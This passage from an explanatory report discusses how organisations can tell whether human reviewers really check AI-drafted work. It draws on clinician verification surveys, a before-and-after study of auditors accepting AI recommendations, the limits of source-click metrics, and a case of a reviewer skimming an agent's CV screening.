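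None of these signs is proof. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians reported verifying, on average, about 70% of what AI drafted for them. Those who trusted the tools more tended to verify less, while those who had seen errors verified more. The survey did not show whether clinicians were skipping only the safe passages or had become complacent. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that a lightly edited draft may be accurate or may have had too little scrutiny. It also describes a study of hospital quality measures in which people were at fault in nearly half of their disagreements with the AI. Whoever rechecks a draft should therefore go back to the sources and not assume that either the person or the AI was right.

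Averages can hide changes in how reviewers answer particular questions. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence in Quality Assessment* followed auditors of mental health notes before and after an AI began recommending answers. The mean review time fell only from 8.77 to 8.06 minutes, and the overall pass rate rose modestly. But pass rates changed greatly on a few questions, where the auditors agreed with the AI very often. The study had no comparison group, so the changes may have had other causes. An organisation can check for the same pattern by comparing how often reviewers accept the AI's answer to each question.

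Source clicks deserve particular caution. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* treats them as partly a measure of what the interface allows, because people can only open the sources they are given. A click also doesn't show that anybody read the page, so if managers set a target for opened sources, reviewers can meet it without reading them.

People can also check real details of an output and still miss what matters. One participant in the experiment by Wu and colleagues had reviewed an agent's screening of three CVs. The participant saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, one of them marked "fit", and "assumed it worked". Only a planted error could have shown that this person had not read the output closely enough, because a log would have shown just that they opened it.
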